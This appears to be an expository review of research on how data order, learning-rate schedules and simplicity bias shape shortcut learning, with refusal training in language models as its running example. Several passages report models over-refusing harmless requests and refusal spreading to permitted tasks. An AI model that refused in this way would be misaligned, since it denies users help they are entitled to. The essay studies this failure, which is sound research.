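Most training runs lower the learning rate as they go, so the order of the examples determines which ones are trained on at a low rate. A common schedule follows a cosine curve from the peak rate down to zero. The first half of the steps then accounts for 82% of the learning rate summed over the run, and the last tenth for less than 0.2%. If a developer sorts refusal examples from easy to hard under this schedule, the easy half gets about four and a half times the weight of the hard half, which could be enough on its own for the shortcut to survive.

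The sum leaves out recency, which works in the other direction. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports how well finished models predict each batch they trained on, following the original training order. Models strongly overfit to the final batches when the learning rate stayed constant or fell only to a tenth of its peak. When the rate fell to zero, the best-predicted batches came slightly before the end.

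*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tested placement directly by training a series of models with the same high-quality data in a different tenth of each run. The data worked best at the point in training whose batches the finished models retained best. When the learning rate drops in steps, that point can come well before the end of training.

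Luo and colleagues found that a falling learning rate shrinks the advantage of sorting text by quality. One way they tried to keep the advantage was to hold the rate constant and average the weights from the last six saved versions of the model, which reduces noise without shrinking the steps. Training on sorted text then gave an average score of 50.95 across eight benchmarks, against 49.94 for shuffled text. With a standard schedule that holds the rate steady and then cuts it almost to zero, the averages were 50.34 for sorted text and 50.56 for shuffled text.

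The best final learning rate also differed, at close to zero for shuffled text and about a third of the peak for sorted text. Researchers who test a curriculum with settings tuned for shuffled data therefore put it at a disadvantage, which may explain some of the disappointing results in this literature.

Other teams have found the same interaction. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), adding more curated text over the last 10% of training gave the best of four results when the learning rate stayed high until that point. With cosine decay, the same addition slightly lowered the score. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* includes 19 comparisons of when to start lowering the rate. In all 19, it was best to keep the rate high after the mathematical text was introduced and lower it only over the last 10% to 40% of the remaining steps.

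Reversing the order of alignment data does not remove the problem, because the hard cases then get the large steps. A constant learning rate does not remove it either, and it can make overwriting look stronger than it would be in practice.

### What counts as difficult

A curriculum needs a measure of difficulty, and researchers have used many. Common ones are the model's loss on an example, the example's length, a score from a judge (a person or another model), and the model's confidence in its answer. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues compared six measures in *Beyond Random Sampling*, a study of over 200 language models. Developers who sort preference pairs from easy to hard also have to choose a measure.

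These measures don't always match common sense. In Elgaar and Amiri's data, ordering by word frequency put the samples with the rarest words first. Many of them were code, which has unusual words but is fairly easy to predict. Samples that repeated a single letter came last.

None of the measures identifies the cases that are hard in the sense that matters for shortcuts, which are those where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. The balloon question is short and uses common words, and a judge would rate it as simple. A model that refuses on alarming words would be confident in its answer, so the question is also easy when measured by confidence. That model's loss would be high, because the correct response is to help. But loss is also high for a mislabelled example, or for a harmful request full of technical terms that should be refused under both rules. A model that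 already understands harm would have low loss on the balloon question, even though the two rules still give different answers to it.

Each measure gives one number for how an example relates to one model or one reader. To find the hard cases, someone has to know what the shortcut is and label whether each request contains the alarming word and whether it is harmful. A developer who sorts refusals by loss or length may end up with requests about balloons and bombs scattered throughout the sequence.

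Most of these experiments also measure how fast a network learns and how accurate it is at the end, usually on test examples much like the training examples, so two orders could give equal accuracy even if they taught the network different rules. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) instead builds its curricula from two conflicting tasks, which makes it possible to tell which one a network is following. The paper describes the record of planned curricula as mixed.

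## An easy and a hard feature taught in either order

Two networks can give the same answers while organising the information inside them differently. It is hard to tell how much of that difference comes from learning order, because networks tend to learn easy things first even from shuffled examples. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, separated order from difficulty. They taught a small network two unrelated features of its input, one easy and one hard, starting with either one, until it computed both correctly.

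### Two features with separate answers

The network takes 32 inputs, each 0 or 1 (the paper's appendix gives 64), and has four hidden layers and two yes-or-no outputs. One output has to match the easy feature, which is the value of a single input. The other has to match the hard feature, which is the sum of four other inputs modulo 2: 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The remaining inputs are noise.

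The hard feature is hard because knowing three of its four inputs gives no clue to the answer, and the fourth always decides between odd and even. The easy feature needs almost no learning, since a linear classifier can recover it with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network. In the main runs, the researchers copied the easy feature's value onto four inputs so that both features used the same number of inputs. When the easy feature used only one input, the pattern was the same but the effect was slightly smaller.

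The two features are statistically independent, so knowing one does not help predict the other. After training on 4,096 examples, the network gave the right answer for both features on new examples.

### How much of the activity a feature explains

Lampinen and colleagues then looked at the last hidden layer, just before the outputs. For each feature, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the activity of every unit from the value of that feature alone. The share of variance that the feature explains is

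R² = 1 − (variance the prediction misses) / (total variance of the activity)

In a made-up layer with two units, the first has an activity of +3 when the easy feature is 1 and −3 when it is 0. The second has an activity of +1 or −1, depending on the hard feature. If all values are equally common, the variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature explains 90% of the total variance and the hard feature 10%. The sign of each unit's activity is still enough for the outputs to recover both features perfectly. A small share of the variance therefore doesn't mean that the network computes the feature badly.

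*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up article for neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the trained network and the hard one only about 5%.

The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but the variance this feature explained kept growing long afterwards. It grew most while accuracy on the hard feature was rising fastest. Most of the units that ended up carrying the most information about the hard feature had started out carrying the most about the easy one. Learning the hard feature seems to have amplified those units, including the signal for the easy feature that they already carried.

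### Changing the order

In one condition, the network learned both features from the start. In the other two, it learned one feature until its performance levelled off, then began to learn the other. Each condition had ten runs.

Teaching the easy feature first gave almost the same result as teaching both together, which makes sense because the network learns the easy one first anyway. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap between the two. The hard feature explained more variance at first, but the easy feature overtook it soon after being introduced and still dominated at the end.

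So learning order could not be the whole explanation. The regression may also have missed some of the network's computation of the hard feature. A network can compute "odd or even" in several ways, and each leaves different intermediate results in its activity. Suppose one unit counts how many of the four inputs are on. The count averages 2 whether the answer is "even" or "odd", so a regression from the answer alone explains none of that unit's variance, even though the unit responds only to the hard feature's inputs.

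To include such activity, the team ran the regression again from all 16 patterns that four inputs can form. This version credits the hard feature with anything that depends only on its own inputs. The gap vanished only when the team combined this way of counting with hard-first training:

| | Counting only the hard feature's answer | Counting all patterns of its inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Both taught together | Easy feature dominates | Large gap remains |
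| Hard feature taught first | Gap narrows, easy feature still dominates | Gap vanishes, sometimes with a slight lead for the hard feature |

Lampinen and colleagues conclude that learned representations are "substantially path-dependent". The follow-up concludes, slightly more cautiously, that learning order and the variety of ways to represent a hard feature together explain most of the gap.

The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of order. The conditions differ in when the network starts to learn each answer, so the feature it learns first probably gets more training in total. The amount of exposure has its own effect. A feature present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%, even though the network computed both perfectly.

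Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, found a similar pattern by disabling units instead of measuring variance. They switched off combinations of units in a small network that had learned 36 kinds of facts about animals, to see which units each kind of fact relied on. The kinds the network learned earlier relied on more units, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. But they did not control the learning order, so the earlier kinds may have been easier.

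### Other networks and other tasks

Most of the tests on other networks varied how difficult the features were, not the order in which they were taught. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify strings of letters, nested brackets and simple English sentences. On letters and brackets, simple features explained more variance than complex ones just before the output. On English sentences, the number of possible answers mattered more, so the identity of a noun explained far more variance than whether it was singular or plural. The pattern could differ in the encoder, the half of the network that reads the input. In the bracket task, nesting depth explained the most variance there, although it is one of the more complex features.

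The team did vary the order for letter strings, by training transformers on one feature at a time. The order left differences, mainly in the encoder. Near the output, these differences looked weaker than in the small network. The ranking of features in the encoder hardly changed after training on the first few, perhaps because the early encoding was already good enough for the later features.

The bias towards easy features can also reverse. In one experiment, image networks had to name the colour, texture and shape of an object. A plain convolutional network favoured colour, the easiest of the three. ResNets, which have extra connections that skip some layers, favoured shape even though they also learned colour first. When the researchers simplified the labels and added two objects for the network to ignore, the ResNets favoured colour and texture instead.

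The training method can reverse the bias in the small network. With the Adam optimizer and a moderate amount of dropout, which switches off random units during training, the hard feature finished slightly ahead. This happened only at the very end of training, and the easy feature still led when accuracy on the hard one had reached 90–95%. Transformers did not show this reversal. Models in ordinary use rarely train until they stop changing, so Lampinen and colleagues expect them to resemble networks at the earlier stage, where easy features dominate.

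Fel, Béthune and colleagues found compatible evidence in a larger network. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, they extracted 10,000 features from a ResNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Simple features, such as the colours of grass and sky, dominated early in training. Complex ones, such as whiskers and insect legs, emerged later and tended to matter less to the network's decisions. Because the simple features also came first, this result can't separate the effect of order from that of difficulty.

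### Different activity, same answers

These experiments show path dependence inside the network but not entrenchment, because the network answered correctly for both features whichever came first. The features were independent and had separate outputs, so the network never had to choose between them. It also used them separately. Lampinen and colleagues could flip every answer about the easy feature, without changing any about the hard one, by pushing the last hidden layer's activity in the direction associated with the easy feature.

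The equivalent for refusals would be a model with two outputs, one for whether a request contains an alarming word and one for whether it would cause harm. Even if alarming words accounted for ten times as much of the model's internal activity as harm, the model could still answer both questions correctly for the balloon request. Entrenchment would mean that the alarming word changes the answer about harm. Testing for that requires two features that compete for the same answer.

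In other experiments, the effects of training order lasted through long periods of shared training. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks on handwritten digits, starting both networks in each pair from the same weights. One network learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, and the other did the reverse. Both then trained on the same batches of all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks reached at least 97% accuracy and came within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Their internal activity still differed, with an average score of 0.139 on a measure where 0 means a perfect match. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the score was 0.190 after 50,000 shared updates, so the difference was not fading.

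The matched networks had equal accuracy but also disagreed on about 3% of individual digits. Mutlu did not compare them with pairs that shared a task order and differed only in their shuffles, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs. Similarity scores can also mislead, because they mostly reflect the features with the most variance. In *Representation biases*, networks trained on the same hard tasks sometimes looked less similar to each other than to networks trained only on easier tasks.

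Language models also keep traces of order, though these mostly reflect what the model saw last. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six similar sets of facts about people with made-up names, one set after another. A simple classifier could use the model's activity to tell names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, the classifier was still about 63% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. When the team trained the model on an early set again, the activity for that set moved to the "most recent" end of the ordering. The model could report with about 80% accuracy when it had learned a name, but only after further fine-tuning for that purpose.

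### Effects on later learning

An internal difference that doesn't affect a network's current answers could still affect what it learns next. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by training new classifiers on the small network's internal activity. In training, the easy and hard features predicted the new label equally well. They then tested the classifiers on cases where only one of the features predicted it. The classifiers relied on both features about equally if both had been weak predictors in training, but clearly favoured the easy one if both had been strong predictors.

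This is one way a harmless internal bias could lead to a shortcut. A model that represents alarming words more strongly than harm may learn from easy refusal cases to rely on those words, even if it can also recognise harm. Teaching it about harm first might weaken that preference, but Lampinen and colleagues do not report whether the classifiers' choices depended on which feature the original network learned first.

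Internal differences can also affect forgetting. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) compared networks that computed the same V-shaped function, |x|, in different ways. They designed one by hand to capture the symmetry between the two sides and trained the others in the usual way. They then repeatedly fine-tuned each network on the right-hand side only, changing the slope and then restoring it. The hand-designed network preserved the left-hand side much better, but only when the changes in slope were small. It lost its advantage when the new target was a sawtooth, which did not fit the symmetry. The study shows that internal structure can affect later forgetting. It does not show that training order produces such structure, because the networks differed in how Lehman and Stanley made them.

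These results may not apply to networks of every size. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained some networks on images with random labels before moving to mostly correct ones. Small networks trained this way made more errors on the final task than networks of the same size that had started with correct labels, even though little of what they had learned from the random labels still showed in their answers. In the largest networks, the starting data made almost no difference. In the experiments with easy and hard features, however, making networks wider had little effect on the gap between the two features, and making them deeper increased it.

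Harwani and Zheng also found an effect in language models with up to 1 billion weights. Models trained first on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended up predicting English less well than models trained first on English. But the models that began with English had also seen more of it, so the groups differed in more than the order of training.

### Finding and editing features

Features that explain more variance take larger edits to override. In the made-up two-unit layer, flipping the hard answer takes a push of just over 1, while flipping the easy one takes just over 3. Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in the trained network, where smaller pushes flipped the hard answers. If a language model represents a shortcut more strongly than the intended rule, overriding the shortcut may take a larger edit.

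The researcher also has to find the feature first, commonly by looking at the directions in which a network's activity varies most. When the team kept only the top two of these directions, the network still got every easy answer right but did no better than chance on the hard ones. It needed at least four directions to improve on the hard ones.

In the follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues accept that "bias" may be the wrong word for these differences, because they reflect real differences in what the network computes. They are more concerned about the conclusions researchers draw from them. Even a successful edit can mislead, because a strong push on one feature can mask the effects of others that normally contribute. Lampinen and colleagues recommend testing a system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking which internal features account for it. In the small network, this would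 show that the easy feature cannot explain the hard answers, so the researcher would know to keep looking.

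## Shortcuts that remain after the intended rule is learned

Alarming words and real harm both predict a refusal, so a model can learn to refuse from either one. The networks in the previous section learned two features because each feature had its own output. When two features predict the same label, networks tend to learn the simpler one first, and sometimes they use only that one. Researchers call this simplicity bias.

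*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an extreme case that Shah and colleagues constructed in 2020. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, always a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to give the label. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the photograph didn't change their answers. Larger networks and several standard remedies did no better. But the 2026 paper examined the strongest components inside such networks and found that the networks do pick up the photographs, so a network can evidently learn a feature that doesn't visibly affect its answers.

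### How a shortcut slows the intended rule

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) attributes the problem to the mechanism that Hebbar and Hubinger later described. Once a network has a feature that works, the error that would have taught it another feature is gone. In one demonstration, a small shift in the training points made two classes barely separable by horizontal position. The network then ignored vertical position, and neither longer training nor a different optimizer changed that.

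Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculate how much learning a shortcut weakens the training signal for the intended rule. Suppose the shortcut is right on 90% of the training cases and the model has learned only the shortcut. The model does best by giving the shortcut's answer a probability of 90%. The cases where the shortcut is right then have an error of 0.1 each and contribute 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the average error. The cases where it is wrong have an error of 0.9 each and contribute 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The average error is 0.18, compared with 0.5 for a model that has learned nothing and gives every answer a probability of one half. The gradient towards the intended rule is therefore 36% of what it would be if the shortcut and the label were unrelated.

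If λ is the share of cases on which the shortcut is right, the general factor is

4λ(1 − λ)

This comes to 75% at λ = 0.75, 19% at 0.95 and 4% at 0.99. At λ = 1 it is zero, which fits the experiment with digits and photographs, where the two halves of an image never conflicted. When λ is below 1, the shortcut slows learning of the intended rule but doesn't prevent it. Hard cases also matter more than their number suggests, since in the example above they make up a tenth of the data but account for half of the remaining error.

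The optimizer and the amount of data also affect which feature a model relies on. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), the shortcut was a single pixel added to images of digits. Muon, a newer optimizer that learns features more evenly, did better than plain gradient descent when the pixel was bright, but worse when the pixel was faint and the digit dominated. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest combined description of the rule and the data. A complex rule takes longer to describe, so it gives a shorter total than the shortcut only when there are enough examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

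### What the network keeps

To test these ideas, Qiu and colleagues built data in which they could set the difficulty of both features. The inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. In one version, the label is the product of ten particular entries, and the shortcut is the product of four others. Longer products are much harder to learn. In a second version, both features are "staircase" functions, which a network can learn one step at a time because each step helps with the next. The shortcut has seven steps and the intended rule has 14. In the main runs of both versions, the shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of cases. The network had two layers and 100 hidden units, and it usually trained on fresh examples throughout, so it could not succeed by memorising them.

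The simpler the shortcut, the longer the network took to learn the intended rule, and even a shortcut almost as complex as the rule caused some delay. The strength of the correlation made little difference until λ reached about 0.8, after which training time rose sharply. With a supply of fresh examples, the network eventually learned the rule perfectly even at λ = 0.99, but with a fixed training set, many of the runs on products never learned it well.

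*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a stronger result for a similar network. The intended rule depends on two inputs jointly, and the shortcut is a single input. If hard cases are rare enough, the network gets nearly every easy case right and nearly every hard case wrong, even after training that would have been enough to learn the rule if there were no shortcut. The proof does not rule out that the network would learn the rule later. In simulations with a larger share of hard cases, the network learned the rule but also kept the shortcut.

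Qiu and colleagues found the same persistence. At high λ, the shortcut remained in the hidden layer and in the last layer long after the network had learned the rule. At λ of about 0.6, it faded. The two features occupied almost separate groups of units, which makes it possible to compare the average weight that the last layer gave to each group:

| | Products: rule | Products: shortcut | Staircases: rule | Staircases: shortcut |
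|---|---|---|---|---|
| After ordinary training | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| Last layer retrained on the original data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Retraining one layer on balanced data, where the shortcut is right exactly half the time, almost removed the shortcut's influence on the answers, even though the hidden layer still contained the shortcut.

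This looks like entrenchment, but the explanation that Qiu and colleagues give has little to do with which feature came first. Let c be the intended rule's contribution to the network's confidence in the right answer, and let s be the shortcut's contribution, which helps on easy cases and hurts on hard ones. The average loss is

−λ log φ(c + s) − (1 − λ) log φ(c − s)

where φ converts a score into a probability. At λ = 0.9, the best value of s is 2.2 when the network has not yet learned the rule. As c grows, the best value falls, but only to about 1.1. (Qiu and colleagues describe it as vanishing in the limit; the formula gives half the starting value.) Keeping some of the shortcut lowers the loss because the shortcut is usually right. The network still answers the hard cases correctly as long as c is larger than s. On an unfamiliar request, where the rule gives only a weak signal, the remaining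 shortcut could decide the answer.

For any given c, the loss has a single minimum in s. Adding the shortcut would therefore still lower the loss of a network that learned the rule first, though the network would learn the shortcut slowly if it was already confident. So the shortcut persists mainly because of the mix of cases, and shuffling or reversing their order would not remove it. Order could still matter in a run that ends before the weights settle.

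### Repair methods that need a separate early phase

Developers often don't know which training cases are hard in this sense. One popular way to find them relies on simplicity bias. Just Train Twice (2021) trains a network briefly, marks the examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network that gives those examples more weight. If the first network has learned only the shortcut, its mistakes are the hard cases. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024) give this idea some theoretical support in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, where they prove that a two-layer network's outputs for easy and hard cases separate early in training if the easy cases are numerous enough and the shortcut is strong enough. Their method, SPARE, groups examples by those outputs and samples the smaller groups more often.

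Qiu and colleagues found that such methods work when the shortcut is much simpler than the rule, as in the version with products. In the staircase version, the network learned parts of both features at the same time, so no early stage existed in which its mistakes came only from the shortcut. The same happened with composite images in which the network had to tell cats from dogs and the shortcut was whether the other half showed a truck or a car. In both cases, the overlap between the examples that the methods marked and the true hard cases stayed below half. Retraining with extra weight on the marked examples brought no improvement: accuracy on the worst group was 42% for a harder staircase task and 53% for the images. (A group is one combination of label and shortcut, so the worst group usually consists of hard cases.)

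This also weakens the second claim in the worry about easy cases, that a model learns the shortcut before the intended rule. That claim holds when the shortcut is far simpler than the rule. Detecting an alarming word is simpler than judging harm, but a shortcut such as "refuse if the request resembles earlier harmful requests" may not be. In that case, an early version of the model might not reveal the shortcut.

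### Starting with balanced data

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, change the order of training to keep the shortcut from forming. The network first trains on a small set with equal numbers from every group. In this set, easy and hard cases push the shortcut's weights in opposite directions and the effects cancel out, so the network has to learn the intended rule. It then receives the remaining data a few examples at a time. The method requires group labels, so someone has to know what the shortcut is.

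Deng and colleagues tested it on three benchmarks. Waterbirds asks whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird, with the background as the shortcut. CelebA asks for hair colour, with gender as the shortcut. CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic, and mentions of particular demographic groups are the shortcut. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in percent:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
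|---|---|---|---|
| All data, ordinary training | 70.0 | 45.0 | 58.2 |
| Balanced set only | 86.9 | 86.1 | 64.7 |
| Extra weight on the worst group throughout (GroupDRO) | 86.7 | 86.3 | 69.4 |
| Balanced set first, then gradual enlargement | 90.3 | 91.0 | 71.5 |
| All data first, then last layer retrained on balanced training data | 90.2 | 80.7 | 58.0 |
| All data first, then last layer retrained on balanced validation data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 |

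Most of the gain over ordinary training comes from the balanced set, and gradual enlargement adds three to five points to what the warm-up achieves. However, average accuracy fell, from 97.1% to 92.4% on Waterbirds. The last two rows are a rough test of the opposite order, with the balanced data last. That order worked about as well or better on Waterbirds, and worse on CelebA. The comparison is imperfect because the retraining changes only one layer and one version uses extra data.

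In a test on artificial data, adding the remaining data gradually after the warm-up gave 93.0% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 74.2% when it was all added at once. Deng and colleagues argue that the optimizer's momentum carries the effect of early learning into later training, but the evidence is mixed. Resetting the momentum after the warm-up made performance decline rapidly on Waterbirds but lowered it by only half a point on the artificial data.

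The learning rate is another possible cause. In the best Waterbirds run, it was 100 times lower during enlargement than during the warm-up, so the unbalanced data could change the weights much less. With no reduction, accuracy on the worst group was 85.4%, lower than with training on the balanced set alone. Training also used the balanced examples more often than the others, and the researchers kept whichever saved version did best on the worst group in validation. The method works, but these results don't show that changing only the order of the examples, with equal exposure and step sizes, would change the rule the network learns.

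More recent work gets similar gains without an unusual order. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, select 10% of the training data and train a network on it in the ordinary way. To choose the examples, they first train a network that relies on the shortcut, by giving more weight to examples it already gets right. They then train a second network to learn what the first one missed. Each network's loss on an example, averaged over training, approximates how much the network must memorise that example and takes little compute to calculate. The two averages give separate difficulty scores for the shortcut and the rule.

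Compared with training on all the data, training on the selected tenth raised accuracy on the worst group from 81.2% to 91.9% on Waterbirds and from 56.6% to 83.4% on coloured digits. The selection needed no group labels, but it relies on the first network learning the shortcut before the rule, so the staircase problem could affect it too.

In their comparisons, choosing the easiest tenth of Waterbirds by a standard score based on a model's error reduced accuracy on the worst group to 39.9%. On coloured digits, it fell to zero. The easiest examples were mostly those on which the shortcut worked, so a curriculum that sorts examples by loss can unintentionally sort them by the shortcut. Choosing the hardest tenth didn't solve this in general, as accuracy was 88.1% on Waterbirds but 28.5% on a set of car images.

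### Shortcuts in alignment data

Pretraining may partly protect language models from relying on shortcuts. Qiu and colleagues found that pretrained image networks relied less on shortcuts than randomly initialized ones, regardless of the shortcut's difficulty. But alignment data can still teach a language model to respond to the wrong cue.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, used a language model to remove the harm from harmful training requests while keeping as much of the rest as possible. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening it legally. A version of Llama 3 without its usual refusals turned down 3.6% of these harmless rewrites. After training on the harmful requests alone, with refusals as the answers, it turned down all of the rewrites. When the training also included ordinary instructions, it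 still turned down 71.4%. So the model had learned to refuse in response to the harmless parts of the requests, which can include phrases as common as "Can you help me".

The content of the harmless examples mattered more than their number. The model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems when the mix included about 22,000 general instructions, but only 1% when it included 248 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. The matched examples weakened safety somewhat. Harmful requests from three test sets succeeded 2% to 8% of the time, compared with at most 1.4% with the general instructions. The wording of refusals also matters. Llama complied with 80% of harmless but alarming-looking questions when Kim and Kim trained it on explanations that named the harmful act, compared with 66% when the explanations referred only to "such a request".

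An over-broad rule can form even if every training answer is appropriate. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four open models of 3 to 8 billion weights on behaviour that is right in one setting and wrong in another. Choosing animals by sex, for example, is normal in breeding, while choosing people that way is usually discrimination. Each training set had about 1,000 questions with answers, and another 1,000 questions tested the setting where the same behaviour would be wrong. A language model judged the answers. The table gives the range of misaligned answers across the models:

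| Training examples | Test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting animals by sex | Gender equality among people | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Privacy of personal data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Factual accounts of dangerous acts | Physical safety of people | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The damage appeared mostly on the matching test, and scores on broader alignment tests hardly changed. Rewording the questions reduced the effect but didn't remove it, so the models were not just reacting to particular words. Bakman and colleagues found that questions from the two settings produced similar internal activity before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning shifted the activity for both sets of questions in similar directions. When they reduced this similarity during training, the models gave fewer misaligned answers in most settings.

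The artificial data might exaggerate the problem, since the researchers designed the questions to resemble each other. But they found a milder version in Dolly, a public set of instructions. One question in it is about which vehicles to avoid if you don't want to risk a flat tyre. Training on 391 questions of this type made models more likely to rank job applicants by age or religion than training on 391 random examples from the same set did.

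The breeding examples are all easy cases, where "select by sex" and "select by sex when breeding animals" give the same answer. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help with the privacy task, because they didn't cover cases where the two rules differ. Adding 50 examples of good answers about privacy to the original 1,000 brought misaligned answers back to about their earlier rate. That is a small number of hard cases, but the models already handled privacy well before fine-tuning, and the 50 examples may only have kept them from losing that ability.

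The experiment supports the claim that easy cases teach an over-broad rule. It does not test order, because Bakman and colleagues mixed the corrective examples with the others.

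## Two conflicting rules taught one after the other

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues taught small transformers two rules that give different answers, each correct in its own context, whereas one of the rules in the shortcut experiments only looked right. They varied how common each rule was at different points in training. They then trained the networks to refuse one of the two tasks and measured how often they also refused the other.

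### Copying the first or the last symbol

Each sequence contains four short labeled strings, followed by a fifth string that the network has to label. In a copy-first sequence, each string's label is its first symbol, so *kqzbn* has the label *k*. In a copy-last sequence, the label is the last symbol, so *oebmq* has the label *q*. Only the four labeled strings show which rule applies. The network has two layers and about 400,000 weights, and it trains for 120 passes through 20,000 sequences.

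Under the constant schedule, half of the sequences follow each rule throughout. Under the shifting schedule, 90% follow the copy-last rule for the first ten passes. That share then falls steadily to 50% by pass 90 and stays there for the last 30 passes, so both groups finish on the same mixture.

All 100 runs with the shifting mix learned to handle new sequences of both kinds, compared with 22 of 100 runs with the constant mix. (The paper's appendix gives 30 runs per schedule.) The runs that failed kept guessing between the first and the last symbol. Starting with mostly copy-first sequences worked just as well. The gap widened when the team drew new sequences for every pass, with 19 of 20 runs succeeding under the shifting mix and none of 20 under the constant one. The constant mix worked reliably at a few other training settings, but at far fewer than the shifting mix.

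Early in training, networks on the shifting schedule mostly copied the last symbol, even when the four examples showed that they should copy the first. Always copying the last symbol is a shortcut that is right on 90% of the early sequences, and the copy-first sequences are the hard cases. Every run learned to follow the examples as copy-first sequences became more common, which would be unexpected if early shortcuts were hard to dislodge. But the networks saw some hard cases throughout training, because one sequence in ten was copy-first from the start.

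### Refusal that spreads to the other task

Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks to answer one of the tasks with a special refusal symbol. That task supplied 90% of the fine-tuning sequences, and the other task supplied 10%, with its usual answers. Networks that had been trained on the constant mix began refusing the other task as well, and their accuracy on it dropped before recovering. Networks that had been trained on the shifting mix did this far less.

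Over-refusal means refusing requests that a model should answer. Here it occurs when the network learns to refuse one task and the refusal spreads to another. The comparison includes only runs that reached at least 90% accuracy on both tasks, so the constant-mix group contains only the minority of its runs that met that threshold.

To find out why the groups differed, the team first removed parts of the networks by replacing a component's output with its average over the test set, which erases what it had computed about a particular input. Without the second attention layer, shifting-mix networks still got 99.1% of copy-last sequences right, but only 2.06% of copy-first ones, about the rate expected from random guessing among 50 symbols. In constant-mix networks, the same change reduced accuracy on both tasks.

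The next test, activation patching, traced the routes more closely. The researchers took a sequence and relabelled its four examples according to the other rule, which made the network switch to the other rule's answer. They then copied one piece of the network's activity from the original run into the new one and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back. One such piece was the keys of the second attention layer, which help determine which earlier symbols the layer reads from. Another was the signal that the final feed-forward layer reads from earlier in the network. The table gives the average share of lost accuracy that each one restored, in percent:

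| Restored activity | Shifting mix: copy-first | Shifting mix: copy-last | Constant mix: copy-first | Constant mix: copy-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys of the second attention layer | 81.2 | 39.0 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| Signal read by the final feed-forward layer | 54.9 | 89.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

After the constant mix, both tasks depended on the same keys. After the shifting mix, copy-first depended mainly on the keys and copy-last mainly on the feed-forward layer, because the first attention layer had already computed the copy-last answer. This separation was partial and varied a lot between runs. The second attention layer could still do copy-last if it received the right input, so Bruijns and colleagues claim only that the two tasks mainly use different routes through the model.

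Before refusal training, the two tasks produced almost identical activity after the constant mix and almost unrelated activity after the shifting mix, measured on pairs of inputs that differed only in the rule. If two tasks produce nearly the same activity, an update that links this activity to refusal will affect both.

The team also compared how specialised each network's components were with how much it over-refused. In two-layer networks, across all schedules and settings, more specialised networks over-refused less (a correlation of −0.70). This included some constant-mix networks that had developed specialised components by chance. That is good evidence that separate circuits limit the spillover, whatever schedule produces them. In four-layer networks, the correlation was only −0.21.

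### An uneven mix without a change of order

The comparison does not isolate an order effect because the two schedules also contain different proportions of copy-first sequences. Over the 120 passes, these make up a third of the sequences on the shifting schedule and half on the constant one.

A further control shows that the mix doesn't need to shift. The team trained five networks on 15% copy-first and 85% copy-last sequences throughout, and five on the reverse. All ten learned both tasks, though more slowly than with the shifting mix, and they also over-refused less. Learning one rule before the other seems to help, and an uneven mix is enough to cause that. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a related trade-off in learning facts about people. When a few people dominate the data, the model gets through an early plateau sooner but then learns more slowly.

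So early dominance of one rule probably helped here because it gave each rule its own circuit. But finishing one rule before starting the other could make the model forget the first. In *A Neural Network Model of Continual Learning with Cognitive Control* (2022), a plain network learned two tasks perfectly when their examples alternated, but progressively forgot the first when the tasks came in separate blocks. The shifting schedule avoids this by keeping both rules in training throughout.

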